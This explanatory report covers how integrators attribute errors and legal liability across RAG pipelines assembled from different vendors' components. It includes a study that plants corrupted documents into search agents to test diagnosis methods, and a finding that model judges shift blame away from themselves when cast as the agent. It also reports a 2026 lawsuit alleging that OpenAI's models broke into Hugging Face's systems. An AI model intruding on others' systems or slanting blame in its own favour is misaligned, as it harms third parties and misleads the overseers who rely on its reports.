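FAIR-RAG is a question-answering system that searches up to three times and checks after each search whether it has enough evidence. (It is unrelated to the similarly named bias correction by Haque, Fu and colleagues.) FAIR-RAG's developers (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, *FAIR-RAG*, 2025) sorted 200 of its errors by cause. A language model suggested the categories, and human experts checked them.

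| Source of the error | Share of 200 errors |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | 32.5% |
| Generation | 31.0% |
| Checking whether the evidence was sufficient | 24.5% |
| Splitting up the question | 9.0% |
| Refining the query | 1.5% |
| Filtering the documents | 1.5% |

These shares depend on the system and on the questions. A pipeline that searches once has no sufficiency check, so it can't make the errors in the third row. On TriviaQA, which asks about obscure facts, retrieval accounted for 47% of errors. On the three sets that require combining several facts, the sufficiency check caused 28% to 32% of errors. Aghajani Asl and colleagues took equal numbers of errors from all four sets, and a different mix would have changed the totals.

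The labelling rule matters just as much. Someone who could choose only between retriever and generator would have to divide the remaining 36.5% between them, so the retriever's share could be anything from 32.5% to 69% even if the other labels stayed the same. Some of the errors already labelled "retrieval" occurred mainly because the corpus didn't contain the information, which no embedder or reranker could have corrected. An integrator can't use these figures to estimate how many of its own errors come from a particular vendor's model.

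### Replacing components

Instead of inspecting wrong answers, an integrator can replace components and see what changes. Suppose it tries a better retriever and a better generator on the same questions, with these invented results:

| | Original generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| **Original retriever** | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| **New retriever** | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Replacing only the retriever raises accuracy by 0.10, and replacing only the generator raises it by 0.05. Together these explain 0.15 of the total gain of 0.30. The other 0.15 appears only when the integrator replaces both, perhaps because the new retriever finds longer documents that only the new generator can use. (Levy and colleagues found the reverse in their search experiments, where combined gains fell short of the sum.)

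How much credit each component gets depends on which one the integrator replaces first. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages over all the possible orders:

| Order | Retriever's gain | Generator's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever first | 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 |
| Generator first | 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25 | 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05 |
| Average | **0.175** | **0.125** |

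The two averages add up to the full 0.30. With two components, this amounts to giving each one its separate gain plus half of the 0.15 that needs both. For n components, the value of component i is

φᵢ = sum over S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where S is any set of the other components, |S| is the number of components in it, and v is the accuracy after replacing the components in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the components in S come before i.

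*Compositional RL* (2026) justifies this formula with the standard argument that it is the only division that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total gain, interchangeable components must get equal shares, and a component that never changes the result must get nothing. If an evaluator adds two measures together, such as accuracy on two sets of questions, each component's share for the combined measure must equal the sum of its shares for the two.

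Calculating exact Shapley values for n components requires testing 2ⁿ pipelines, or eight for an embedder, a reranker and a generator. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) does this for agents with four modules, which takes 16 combinations per model tested. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tests all 32 combinations of five optional parts of an agent. On questions that require several facts, tool use had a value of +0.177 and a planning module had −0.029, so adding the planner lowered accuracy on average. On maths problems, an agent with three of the parts scored 0.43 and one with all five scored 0.24. The module that made the agent reflect on its work had a value of +0.004 on the multi-fact questions and +0.065 on the maths problems.

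### What the division doesn't prove

In the invented example, 0.175 is the retriever's average contribution to this improvement. It doesn't mean that the old retriever caused 58% of the wrong answers. The value also depends on which new generator is used. Suppose a different new generator scores 0.80 with the old retriever and 0.90 with the new one. The retriever's value falls to 0.10 and the generator's rises to 0.20, although neither retriever has changed.

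Shapley values for a single answer may not show whether the integrator needs to replace one component or both. In the hospital example, R1 and G1 together gave a nurse the adult dose for a child, and replacing either one would have prevented the error. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the retriever and the generator each get a Shapley value of 0.5. The two components also get 0.5 each in an assistant whose embedder can't find Korean documents and whose generator can't write usable Korean, even though only replacing both would help. An integrator should therefore keep the results for every combination of components, not just the Shapley values.

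The equal split comes from the requirement to treat interchangeable components equally and doesn't reflect how well either vendor did its job. A component can have a large value simply because a much better one has come onto the market. Whether a vendor broke a promise or is legally responsible is a separate question.

### Planting a fault and looking for it

To test a diagnostic method, researchers need failures whose cause they already know. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, created such failures in search agents with a benchmark called AgenticRAG-FP. They corrupted one step of a recorded run and had the same agent redo the remaining steps, so that it could react to the fault. If the final answer was wrong, a diagnostic method had to identify the corrupted step.

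For the content faults, they changed one fact in documents that were otherwise relevant. The agents used GPT-4o-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 with BM25. Four methods tried to find the fault:

- **Coverage** picks the earliest step whose documents contain too few words from the correct answer.
- **The judge** is a language model from the other developer that reads the record of the run.
- **Frozen-hop repair** redoes one step's search with clean documents, leaves the other steps alone and asks for a new answer. It picks the first step whose repair produces the correct answer.
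- **Suffix regeneration** repairs a step in the same way but then lets the agent redo everything after it.

The table shows how often each method named the right step.

| Method | Fault at step 1 (91 failures) | Fault at step 2 (51 failures) | Fault at step 3 (35 failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Judge | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Frozen-hop repair | 0.88 | 0.59 | not tested |
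| Suffix regeneration | 0.92 | 0.14 | not tested |

Coverage found every fault at step 1 only because it always picked step 1. Suffix regeneration did badly on faults at step 2, probably because redoing the run from step 1 also replaced the corrupted second step, which corrected the answer and led the method to pick the wrong step. Of the 51 faults at step 2, frozen-hop repair found 30 and the judge found 25, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.33).

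For one question, an agent had to name the president of a country that had set up a truth commission with Indonesia. Pothuru and colleagues replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the documents at step 2, and the agent's final answer was that the president's name wasn't available. Coverage and suffix regeneration attributed the error to step 1, and the judge attributed it to step 3. Only frozen-hop repair correctly identified step 2.

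These scores probably overstate what an integrator could achieve on live traffic, because all four methods received the correct answer. An integrator investigating a complaint may know that answer, but one monitoring thousands of queries won't. The agents also ran with their vendors' default randomness, and Pothuru and colleagues didn't repeat the runs without a fault, so some of the failures might have happened anyway. In a second experiment with more obvious faults, such as empty search results, no method found more than 48% of the faults at steps 2 and 3.

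Most of the planted faults didn't cause a wrong answer. The agents still answered correctly after 71% of the content faults at step 1, 70% at step 2 and 27% at step 3, often because a later search could find the clean documents. An integrator that investigates only wrong answers will therefore miss many of a component's mistakes. Even a correct diagnosis identifies only a step, which may include both a query from the generator and a search by the retriever, so the integrator still has to work out which vendor's component was at fault.

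A judge's opinion can also depend on the role it is given. Li, Wu and colleagues wrote 100 deliberately ambiguous failures involving two AI agents and asked models whether to blame the agent that did the work or its circumstances. GPT-5.1 changed its answer in 26 cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 39, when told it was that agent instead of an outside auditor. In most of these cases, the model blamed circumstances when it was the agent and blamed the agent when it was the auditor. An integrator can ask a judge in both roles and have a person review the cases where its answers differ.

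### Faults in the settings

The fault may also lie in the software and settings that connect the models. *Configuring RAG Systems* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied 654 resolved configuration problems in ten popular open-source RAG systems and recorded the pipeline stages where each problem started and first became visible.

In 33% of cases, the problem appeared at a different stage from the one that caused it. Often the cause was in the initial setup, but the problem appeared only when the system was indexing documents or generating an answer. In one case, a user of a note-taking assistant chose a mode called "Active Note", expecting the generator to read the whole note. The mode instead searched the note for similar passages and passed only those to the generator. The user saw a poor answer and could easily have blamed the language model.

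Problems whose causes were at least two stages away took longer to resolve. For bugs in the system's own code, the median was 165 hours, 2.83 times the 58.5 hours for causes in the same or the next stage. But the time didn't rise steadily with distance: the median was 357 hours for causes three stages away and only 47 for those four stages away. Chen and colleagues also chose the two-stage cut-off after trying several, partly because it gave the largest ratio, so 2.83 is probably an overestimate. They measured calendar time, which includes waiting for someone to start work.

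The most common cause on the system's side was poor adaptation to the external systems that the RAG software connects to, such as a language model, embedder, reranker or database. It accounted for 184 of the 654 problems, or 28%. Users' mistakes in choosing or setting up external systems accounted for another 15%. This is some of the most direct evidence that connecting separately made components causes failures, although the study has no comparison group of single-vendor systems.

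The study also covers breakdowns more than wrong answers. In 86% of cases the system crashed, a stage failed, or the software ignored a setting, and only 11% involved poor answers. Commercial products may have a different mix. Still, tracing causes was difficult even with full access to the code and the developers' discussions. After several rounds, the researchers agreed less on where a problem started (a kappa of 0.74) than on where it appeared (0.89).

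### What an integrator has to record

An integrator can run these tests only if it has saved what each component received and returned. Response times and error messages aren't enough, because they don't show whether the exclusion clause was in the prompt. The table combines records that Darapaneni et al. and Chen et al. recommend with others that the tests above need.

| Record | What it makes possible | Can the integrator get it? |
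|---|---|---|
| The user's question and every rewritten query | Repeating the search without the rewrite | Yes, if its own software does the rewriting |
| Corpus version, settings and access filters | Checking whether the retriever could have found the evidence | Yes, for the parts it runs |
| Candidates and scores before and after reranking | Separating the embedder from the reranker | Yes, if it calls them separately |
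| The full prompt and answer | Running the generator again with documents added or removed | Yes, if its own software builds the prompt |
| The exact version of each model | Repeating the run on the same system | Not always, since an "@latest" name can hide it |
| The probabilities of other possible answers | Seeing whether a document nearly changed the answer | Only if the vendor supplies them |
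| The generator's internal activations | Tracing how a document influenced the answer | Only if it has the model's weights |

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) show what the last row can add. They mapped how information flowed from the documents through Llama 3 8B to its answers, using 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from each of three question sets. In the wrong answers, information passed through fewer steps and depended more heavily on a few words. They used these maps to detect many errors and correct some of them. This kind of analysis could help explain why a generator went wrong despite having the right document. But if an integrator rents its generator, only the vendor can do the analysis, and the vendor may lack the retriever's records.

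Some vendors also store recent prompts for a while to save computing time. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that the integrator can't inspect this cache and can control it only through its contract with the vendor.

A complete log creates a privacy problem because it holds users' questions and possibly confidential documents. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest recording which chunks the system retrieved and storing the full text only in certain cases, for example when someone relied on the answer or the system referred it to a person. If the corpus changes, this reduces what must be stored by less than it seems to, because the integrator also has to keep old versions of its documents. Otherwise, once the company has deleted last year's configuration guide, a chunk number won't show what the generator read.

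Even with a perfect log, not every test is repeatable. A generator's answers vary, so the integrator should run both the original and the altered prompt several times before concluding that a document made the difference. It also has to run these tests before the vendor retires the model.

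## Who is held responsible when the components come from different companies?

An integrator that traces a wrong answer to a vendor's reranker may still have to compensate the customer. Users usually complain to the company they dealt with, and in the best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake, a tribunal made the company that had dealt with the customer pay. Vendors often hold the information that would explain a failure but have fewer legal duties towards the people it harms. Newer European rules place more responsibility on vendors but leave many harms uncovered.

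Lawyers often use the term "deployer" for the organisation that puts an AI system to use. A hospital that assembles its own assistant is both integrator and deployer, while an employer that buys a finished hiring product is only the deployer.

### How far each company can see

In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) describe an "accountability horizon", the point in a supply chain beyond which a company cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but often nothing further. For example, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) records that IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one. If one of those clients sold its application to a bank, the bank would be three steps away from OpenAI and might not know that OpenAI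 was involved.

Knowing every company's name would not be enough to assign responsibility, because each company knows only part of the system. The vendor of an embedding model doesn't know whether a customer will use it to search recipes or medical records, and the customer doesn't know how the vendor trained and tested it. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in a chain can add its own standing instructions to a language model but sees only the ones it wrote.

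Building a system from different companies' components worsens the older "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Researchers first studied this problem mostly within single organisations, where a manager could at least question every team, but no one has that authority over separate vendors.

According to Cobbe and colleagues, many laws require a company to assess and control the risks of its AI system. The company can do this only if it knows both how the system was built and how people use it, but in a supply chain there may be no company that knows both.

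### Three hiring tools that each pass

Hiring software is a good test case because companies often assemble it from several vendors' products and discrimination law gives a numerical standard to check it against. The main study, *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026), describes a pipeline in which a parser extracts qualifications from CVs, a ranking model orders the applicants, and a threshold set by the employer decides who goes forward. Each part can look unbiased when tested alone even though the three together discriminate.

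The usual standard in the US is the four-fifths rule. It compares the selection rates of two groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of the less-selected group / selection rate of the most-selected group

A ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and calls for a closer look. Suppose 10,000 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, with these invented results:

| Stage | Group A remaining | Group B remaining | Impact ratio of this stage |
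|---|---|---|---|
| Parser reads the CV correctly | 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.90 |
| Ranking model shortlists the applicant | 5,000 | 4,050 | 0.90 |
| Applicant clears the threshold | 1,000 | 729 | 0.90 |

Every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the pipeline selects 10% of group A and 7.29% of group B, a ratio of 0.73. If any one of the three stages treated the groups equally, the ratio would rise to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the pipeline would pass. The parser's vendor, the ranking model's vendor and the employer could therefore each have prevented the failure, but each can truthfully say that its own stage met the standard.

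Sharma and Molamohammadi suggest that such failures may instead occur because the companies define fairness differently. The parser's vendor might hide each applicant's race and sex, the ranking model's vendor might aim for equal selection rates, and the employer might check only whether the results meet the four-fifths rule. Hiding race and sex doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because other details in a CV can reveal them.

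The problem is also difficult to correct because the employer, which has the legal duty to stop discriminating, can't retrain the ranking model, and the vendor that can retrain it doesn't control the employer's threshold. Sharma and Molamohammadi based these conclusions on existing research and laws rather than product tests, so they explain how compliant parts can discriminate together but don't show how often this happens.

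### New York's law and the 5% figure

New York City requires audits of hiring software but places the duties on the companies that use it. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city department that enforces Local Law 144, explains that employers and employment agencies may not use an automated hiring tool without a bias audit and notices to candidates. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must publish a summary. Enforcement began in July 2023.

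The law gives vendors no duties. According to Sharma and Molamohammadi, a vendor can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules don't specify how an auditor should get access to the algorithm. The rules also leave unclear whether "the tool" means the parser, the ranking model or the whole pipeline. An employer could have an auditor check each stage in the table above and publish three good results even though the system as a whole fails.

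Sharma and Molamohammadi report that only 5% of employers posted the audits the law required. The figure comes from *Null Compliance* (2024), a study in which 155 students checked 391 employers for audit reports and notices about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports (4.6%) and 13 notices (3.3%).

Nobody outside the 391 employers knows how many of them the law covered, so we can't conclude that 95% broke it. The compliance rate would be 50% if 36 of them used a covered tool, and 6% if 300 did.

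Employers have a lot of freedom to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. It covers a score, tag or ranking only if the employer relies on nothing else, weights it above every other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software, and only the one that gave its score more weight than any other factor would need an audit. A report might also be missing because the employer is still looking for an auditor, has put the report somewhere hard to find, or hasn't heard of the law. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a missing report is a violation, which is the situation *Null Compliance* is named after.

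Some employers may also have done an audit and kept it private. The highest fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published audit that shows bias could lead to a more expensive discrimination case. This might be why nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8.

The city has had similar trouble. New York State's Comptroller audited the department in December 2025 and found that it struggled to identify violations, particularly when employers hadn't disclosed that they used AI, according to a summary posted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The company blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17. Stricter enforcement would reveal more about employers but would not give them more information from their vendors.

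### Explanations that pass through several companies

A deployer that has to answer for a system it can't inspect can ask each vendor for an explanation and combine the explanations. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) studies how well this works when an employer has to explain a hiring decision.

They used a common type of explanation that estimates how much a small change in the input would change the output. Suppose the parser's vendor reports that an extra year of work raises an applicant's experience score by 2 points, and the ranking model's vendor reports that each of those points raises the final score by 3. The employer multiplies the two numbers and tells the applicant that an extra year is worth 6 points. If both vendors overestimate by 20%, the correct figure of 6 becomes 2.4 × 3.6 = 8.64, or 44% too high. If a third vendor in the chain also overestimated by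 20%, the result would be 73% too high.

Hopkins, Cen and colleagues proved a general limit for a chain of d companies:

expected error at the end ≤ C^(d−1) × error at the start + K × (1 + C + … + C^(d−2))

Here the error is the squared distance between the combined explanation and the correct one, and C and K are constants that depend on the models and on how noisy each explanation is. If C is 2 and there are four companies, the first company's error can grow eightfold, and the other three can add as much as 7K. The growth is exponential only if C is greater than 1, so sufficiently stable models and accurate explanations would avoid it.

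They also ran simulations with chains of small neural networks, each passing its outputs to the next. In 50 trials, they compared the combined explanation with one made by a company that could query the whole system. The two explanations diverged more as the chain grew longer and as each model took inputs from more suppliers. People who followed the combined explanation also had to change more about themselves to get a different decision.

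The networks learned from artificial data and produced a single number, so the results don't carry over directly to a pipeline that retrieves documents and writes prose. But they suggest that an employer would learn more from testing the whole system than from collecting a summary from each vendor. Such tests can take hundreds or thousands of queries to produce one explanation, and each vendor would have to permit them.

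### A few vendors with many customers

Whether an integrator can demand that kind of access depends partly on its bargaining power. Cen and colleagues used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents dated November 2022 to October 2026. After they removed organisations that appeared only once or twice, 4,520 remained. The table covers established ties between companies, including supply contracts, investments and partnerships.

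| Type of tie | Companies | Share held by the top 10% | Equal-sized companies with the same concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51 |
| Supply of products and services | 1,705 | 79.2% | 40 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38 |

The last column is 1 divided by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a standard measure of concentration. Cen and colleagues calculated the HHI by squaring each company's share of the ties and adding the results. Four companies with a quarter each would have an HHI of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and 1 / 0.25 = 4. Although 1,204 companies have ties that involve models, those ties are about as concentrated as if 28 companies held equal shares.

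These figures count reported relationships, so a small pilot project can count as much as a contract worth billions. Cen and colleagues started their searches from 36 large model developers, which makes those developers look more central, but they expect counting revenue would show even more concentration. They conclude that concentration has risen since 2022, but their evidence is mixed. The top companies' share rose, but so did 1/HHI, which is higher when ties are more evenly spread.

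A large vendor loses little if one small integrator leaves, while the integrator may depend on the vendor for its whole product. Cobbe and colleagues argue that this imbalance lets vendors offer standard contracts that smaller customers can't negotiate. Market concentration could also make regulation easier, since a rule for a few dozen vendors would reach thousands of products.

### What vendor contracts disclaim

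According to Cobbe and colleagues, AI vendors typically disclaim liability for what happens when customers use their services, while keeping the right to change or withdraw them. Suppose an integrator pays a reranker's vendor $2,000 a year and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. If the reranker causes an error that costs the integrator $100,000, the integrator can recover at most $2,000, even if a log proves the cause.

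Contracts can also assign legal roles that don't match what the companies do. European data protection law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to process personal data and has most of the duties, from a processor, which follows the controller's instructions. Vendors usually describe themselves as processors, even when they use customers' data to improve their own services. The EU's highest court has repeatedly held that a company's role depends on what it does, regardless of its label in the contract, but this makes a difference only once someone brings a case or starts an investigation.

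A disclaimer binds only the companies that agreed to it. A job applicant never signed the contract between the employer and its vendors, so in principle the applicant could still sue a vendor, but would first have to find out that the vendor exists.

### One wrong rejection under four laws

Suppose an employer uses an AI assistant to screen applications for a nursing job. The embedder, reranker and generator come from three vendors, and a fourth company assembled the product. One applicant's nursing licence is listed on the last page of a long CV. The reranker leaves that page out, the generator tags the applicant "not qualified: no licence", and the employer's software rejects everyone with that tag. The table shows who would have duties under each law if that law applied to this job.

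| Law | Who has the main duties | What a component's vendor owes | What the applicant gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employer | Nothing | A notice and published selection rates |
| EU AI Act | Integrator and employer | Information and technical access for the integrator | An explanation from the employer |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Integrator, and the maker of a defective component | Compensation for some kinds of damage | Nothing for the lost job alone |
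| Colorado's AI act, as Sharma and Molamohammadi describe it | Developers and deployers | Documentation, if it counts as a developer | Protection against discrimination |

New York's audit compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, and the law was not designed to find individual false statements. If the reranker drops the last page of every long CV regardless of who wrote it, the system could still get a perfect score.

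The EU AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. Under the Act, the integrator is the system's "provider" and must manage risks, keep records and test for accuracy. Article 25 requires the integrator and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the integrator needs to comply. The integrator could use this requirement to ask the reranker's vendor how the model handles long documents. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

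Vendors of general-purpose models must also give integrators documentation on what their models can and can't do. The European Commission's guidelines describe general-purpose models as ones that can generate text, images or video, so the duty probably covers the generator but not the embedder or reranker. In this case, the clearest duty to disclose information would fall on a different vendor from the one whose model dropped the page.

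Article 25 also covers companies that turn an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for instance by using a general document assistant to screen applicants. Such a company takes over the provider's duties, and the original provider has to cooperate with it unless it has clearly stated that customers may not use its system in that way. Cobbe and colleagues warned in 2023, when the Act was still a draft, that it could make companies responsible for technology they could not check, a problem that the final text reduces but does not remove.

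The Act's duties for recruitment systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. A contract that an integrator signs now could still be running then, so it makes sense to agree on access to information in advance.

The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It provides compensation for death, injury, property damage and loss of personal data files, but not for losing a job opportunity. It would therefore be much more useful to the four-year-old in the hospital example than to someone who lost a job opportunity, if the adult dose caused an injury and a company had sold the assistant to the hospital.

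That child's family could claim compensation from the company that made the assistant, and also from the maker of any component whose defect made the whole product defective. When several companies are liable, the family can recover the full amount from any one of them, and no contract between the companies can take that right away. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. This partly makes up for the vendors holding the information.

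The hospital's retriever and generator each worked as designed, so a court might find neither defective. The directive also protects a component's maker when the fault lies in the design of the product around it. The company that combined the two components could therefore be the only one liable. That seems fair if it could have tested them together, but less fair if neither vendor disclosed how its component behaved.

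Colorado's act would impose duties on both developers and deployers. In the version that Sharma and Molamohammadi analysed, which was due to take effect in June 2026, companies would have to document their assessments of the system's effects and notify the state's Attorney General within 90 days of discovering discrimination. The act didn't define what information those assessments need. Colorado had already postponed the start date once, from February, so an integrator should check the current text before relying on these duties. The duties would help the rejected nurse only if the missing page was part of a pattern that disadvantaged a protected group.

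### What courts have decided

The clearest ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot told a customer whose grandmother had died that they could claim a reduced fare after the trip, but another page on the airline's website said the opposite. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages.

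The ruling doesn't identify the component that failed. The chatbot may have searched the website and missed the right page, found the page and misread it, or not searched at all. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, and the tribunal didn't need any to decide the case. As a result, the customer did not have to prove how the software worked, but the public record contains nothing that another integrator could use to avoid the same mistake.

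In the California case *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant argued that Workday, whose software screens candidates for many employers, discriminated against people like him. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, note that a July 2024 order let him pursue the claim that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The court didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated, and it didn't have to establish which part of the software rejected him. If the agency argument succeeds, a vendor that makes hiring decisions on an employer's behalf could be liable alongside the employer. An embedder's vendor would be harder to hold liable this way, because it supplies similarity scores and may not know that anyone is using them for hiring.

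On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The complaint followed several alleged cyberattacks, including one in July in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was running the models itself, so there was no integrator to share the blame. The case could help define what safeguards a developer owes the public, but it is unlikely to settle how to divide responsibility among the vendors in a pipeline.

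### Making the deployer pay

A person harmed by a pipeline may need several kinds of remedy. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. The employer can do the first three for the rejected nurse by withdrawing the rejection, reconsidering the application and paying for any loss. It can prevent some repeats by having a person check every rejection, but only the reranker's vendor can change how its model treats long documents for all its customers.

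If an employer screens job applicants with a system built from three models, holding the employer liable as the deployer lets an applicant bring one claim against a party they can identify, without first working out which model failed. The employer also chose to use the system and can stop using it. Under strict liability, it would have to pay even if it had been careful. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, some scholars have already argued for strict liability because of the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many parties contribute to a harm.

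Strict liability would encourage deployers to test more and to choose better vendors, but only if they can tell which vendors are better. Blycha and colleagues warn that it could discourage companies from using AI agents unless they have practical ways to manage and insure the risk. Their proposed solution is a legal registry for AI agents, so they have an interest in the problem looking severe. Still, a small integrator with a $2,000 contract could hardly pay the damages for a serious injury by itself.

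### Dividing liability by control

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the deployer mainly responsible but also giving the other companies duties based on what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Microsoft, which sells AI services, funded the research.

This does more than New York's law to hold companies responsible for what they can fix, but it can be hard to apply. In the hiring example with three equal impact ratios, the companies contributed equally to the failure, and each could have prevented it. In the hospital example, neither vendor knew about the other's component. If an injured person had to prove each company's share, the technical investigation could cost more than the compensation.

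The Product Liability Directive avoids much of this by letting the injured person collect from one liable company and leaving the companies to divide the cost afterwards. Extending that approach to other harms, such as discrimination, would spare applicants from tracing the fault themselves. Dividing the cost would work only if vendors couldn't disclaim their whole share in a standard contract. Otherwise the deployer would still pay for faults it couldn't have found.

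### Auditing the system and informing its integrator

Liability applies after someone has been harmed. Sharma and Molamohammadi also want auditors to test the components both separately and together before deployment, after every vendor update, and at least every three months. These tests would have caught the pipeline with an impact ratio of 0.73. They would also cost far more than New York's yearly audit, so a small employer might reasonably test everything once and repeat only the full-pipeline test after an update.

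An audit that only tested selection rates wouldn't reveal that the reranker drops the last page of long CVs, so auditors would also need to check a sample of individual decisions against the original applications. Employers also need applicant data held by job platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed for audits, but Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that the platforms have no obligation to share it.

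Disclosure duties would make both audits and liability work better. Sharma and Molamohammadi's list includes each tool's definition of fairness, known limitations, version history and update timing. Vendors could provide most of this without revealing trade secrets, and a regulator could start with the relatively few companies that supply most of the market. Cobbe and colleagues add that documents about one company's model are of limited help unless someone also records how the companies' systems connect. The integrator is the obvious company to keep that record because it chose the components.

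Written disclosures can still be inaccurate or omit the fact that matters. For example, no vendor would think to report that its retriever is unsafe with a generator it has never seen. For high-risk uses, the most valuable duty on vendors would probably be to let integrators and auditors test the exact version in use, including with harmful questions that the vendor's ordinary terms might forbid, and to keep that version available long enough to investigate a complaint. The AI Act's requirement for a written agreement on technical access could support this, but it leaves the companies to negotiate the details, and a small integrator would have little leverage over a vendor that doesn't need its business.
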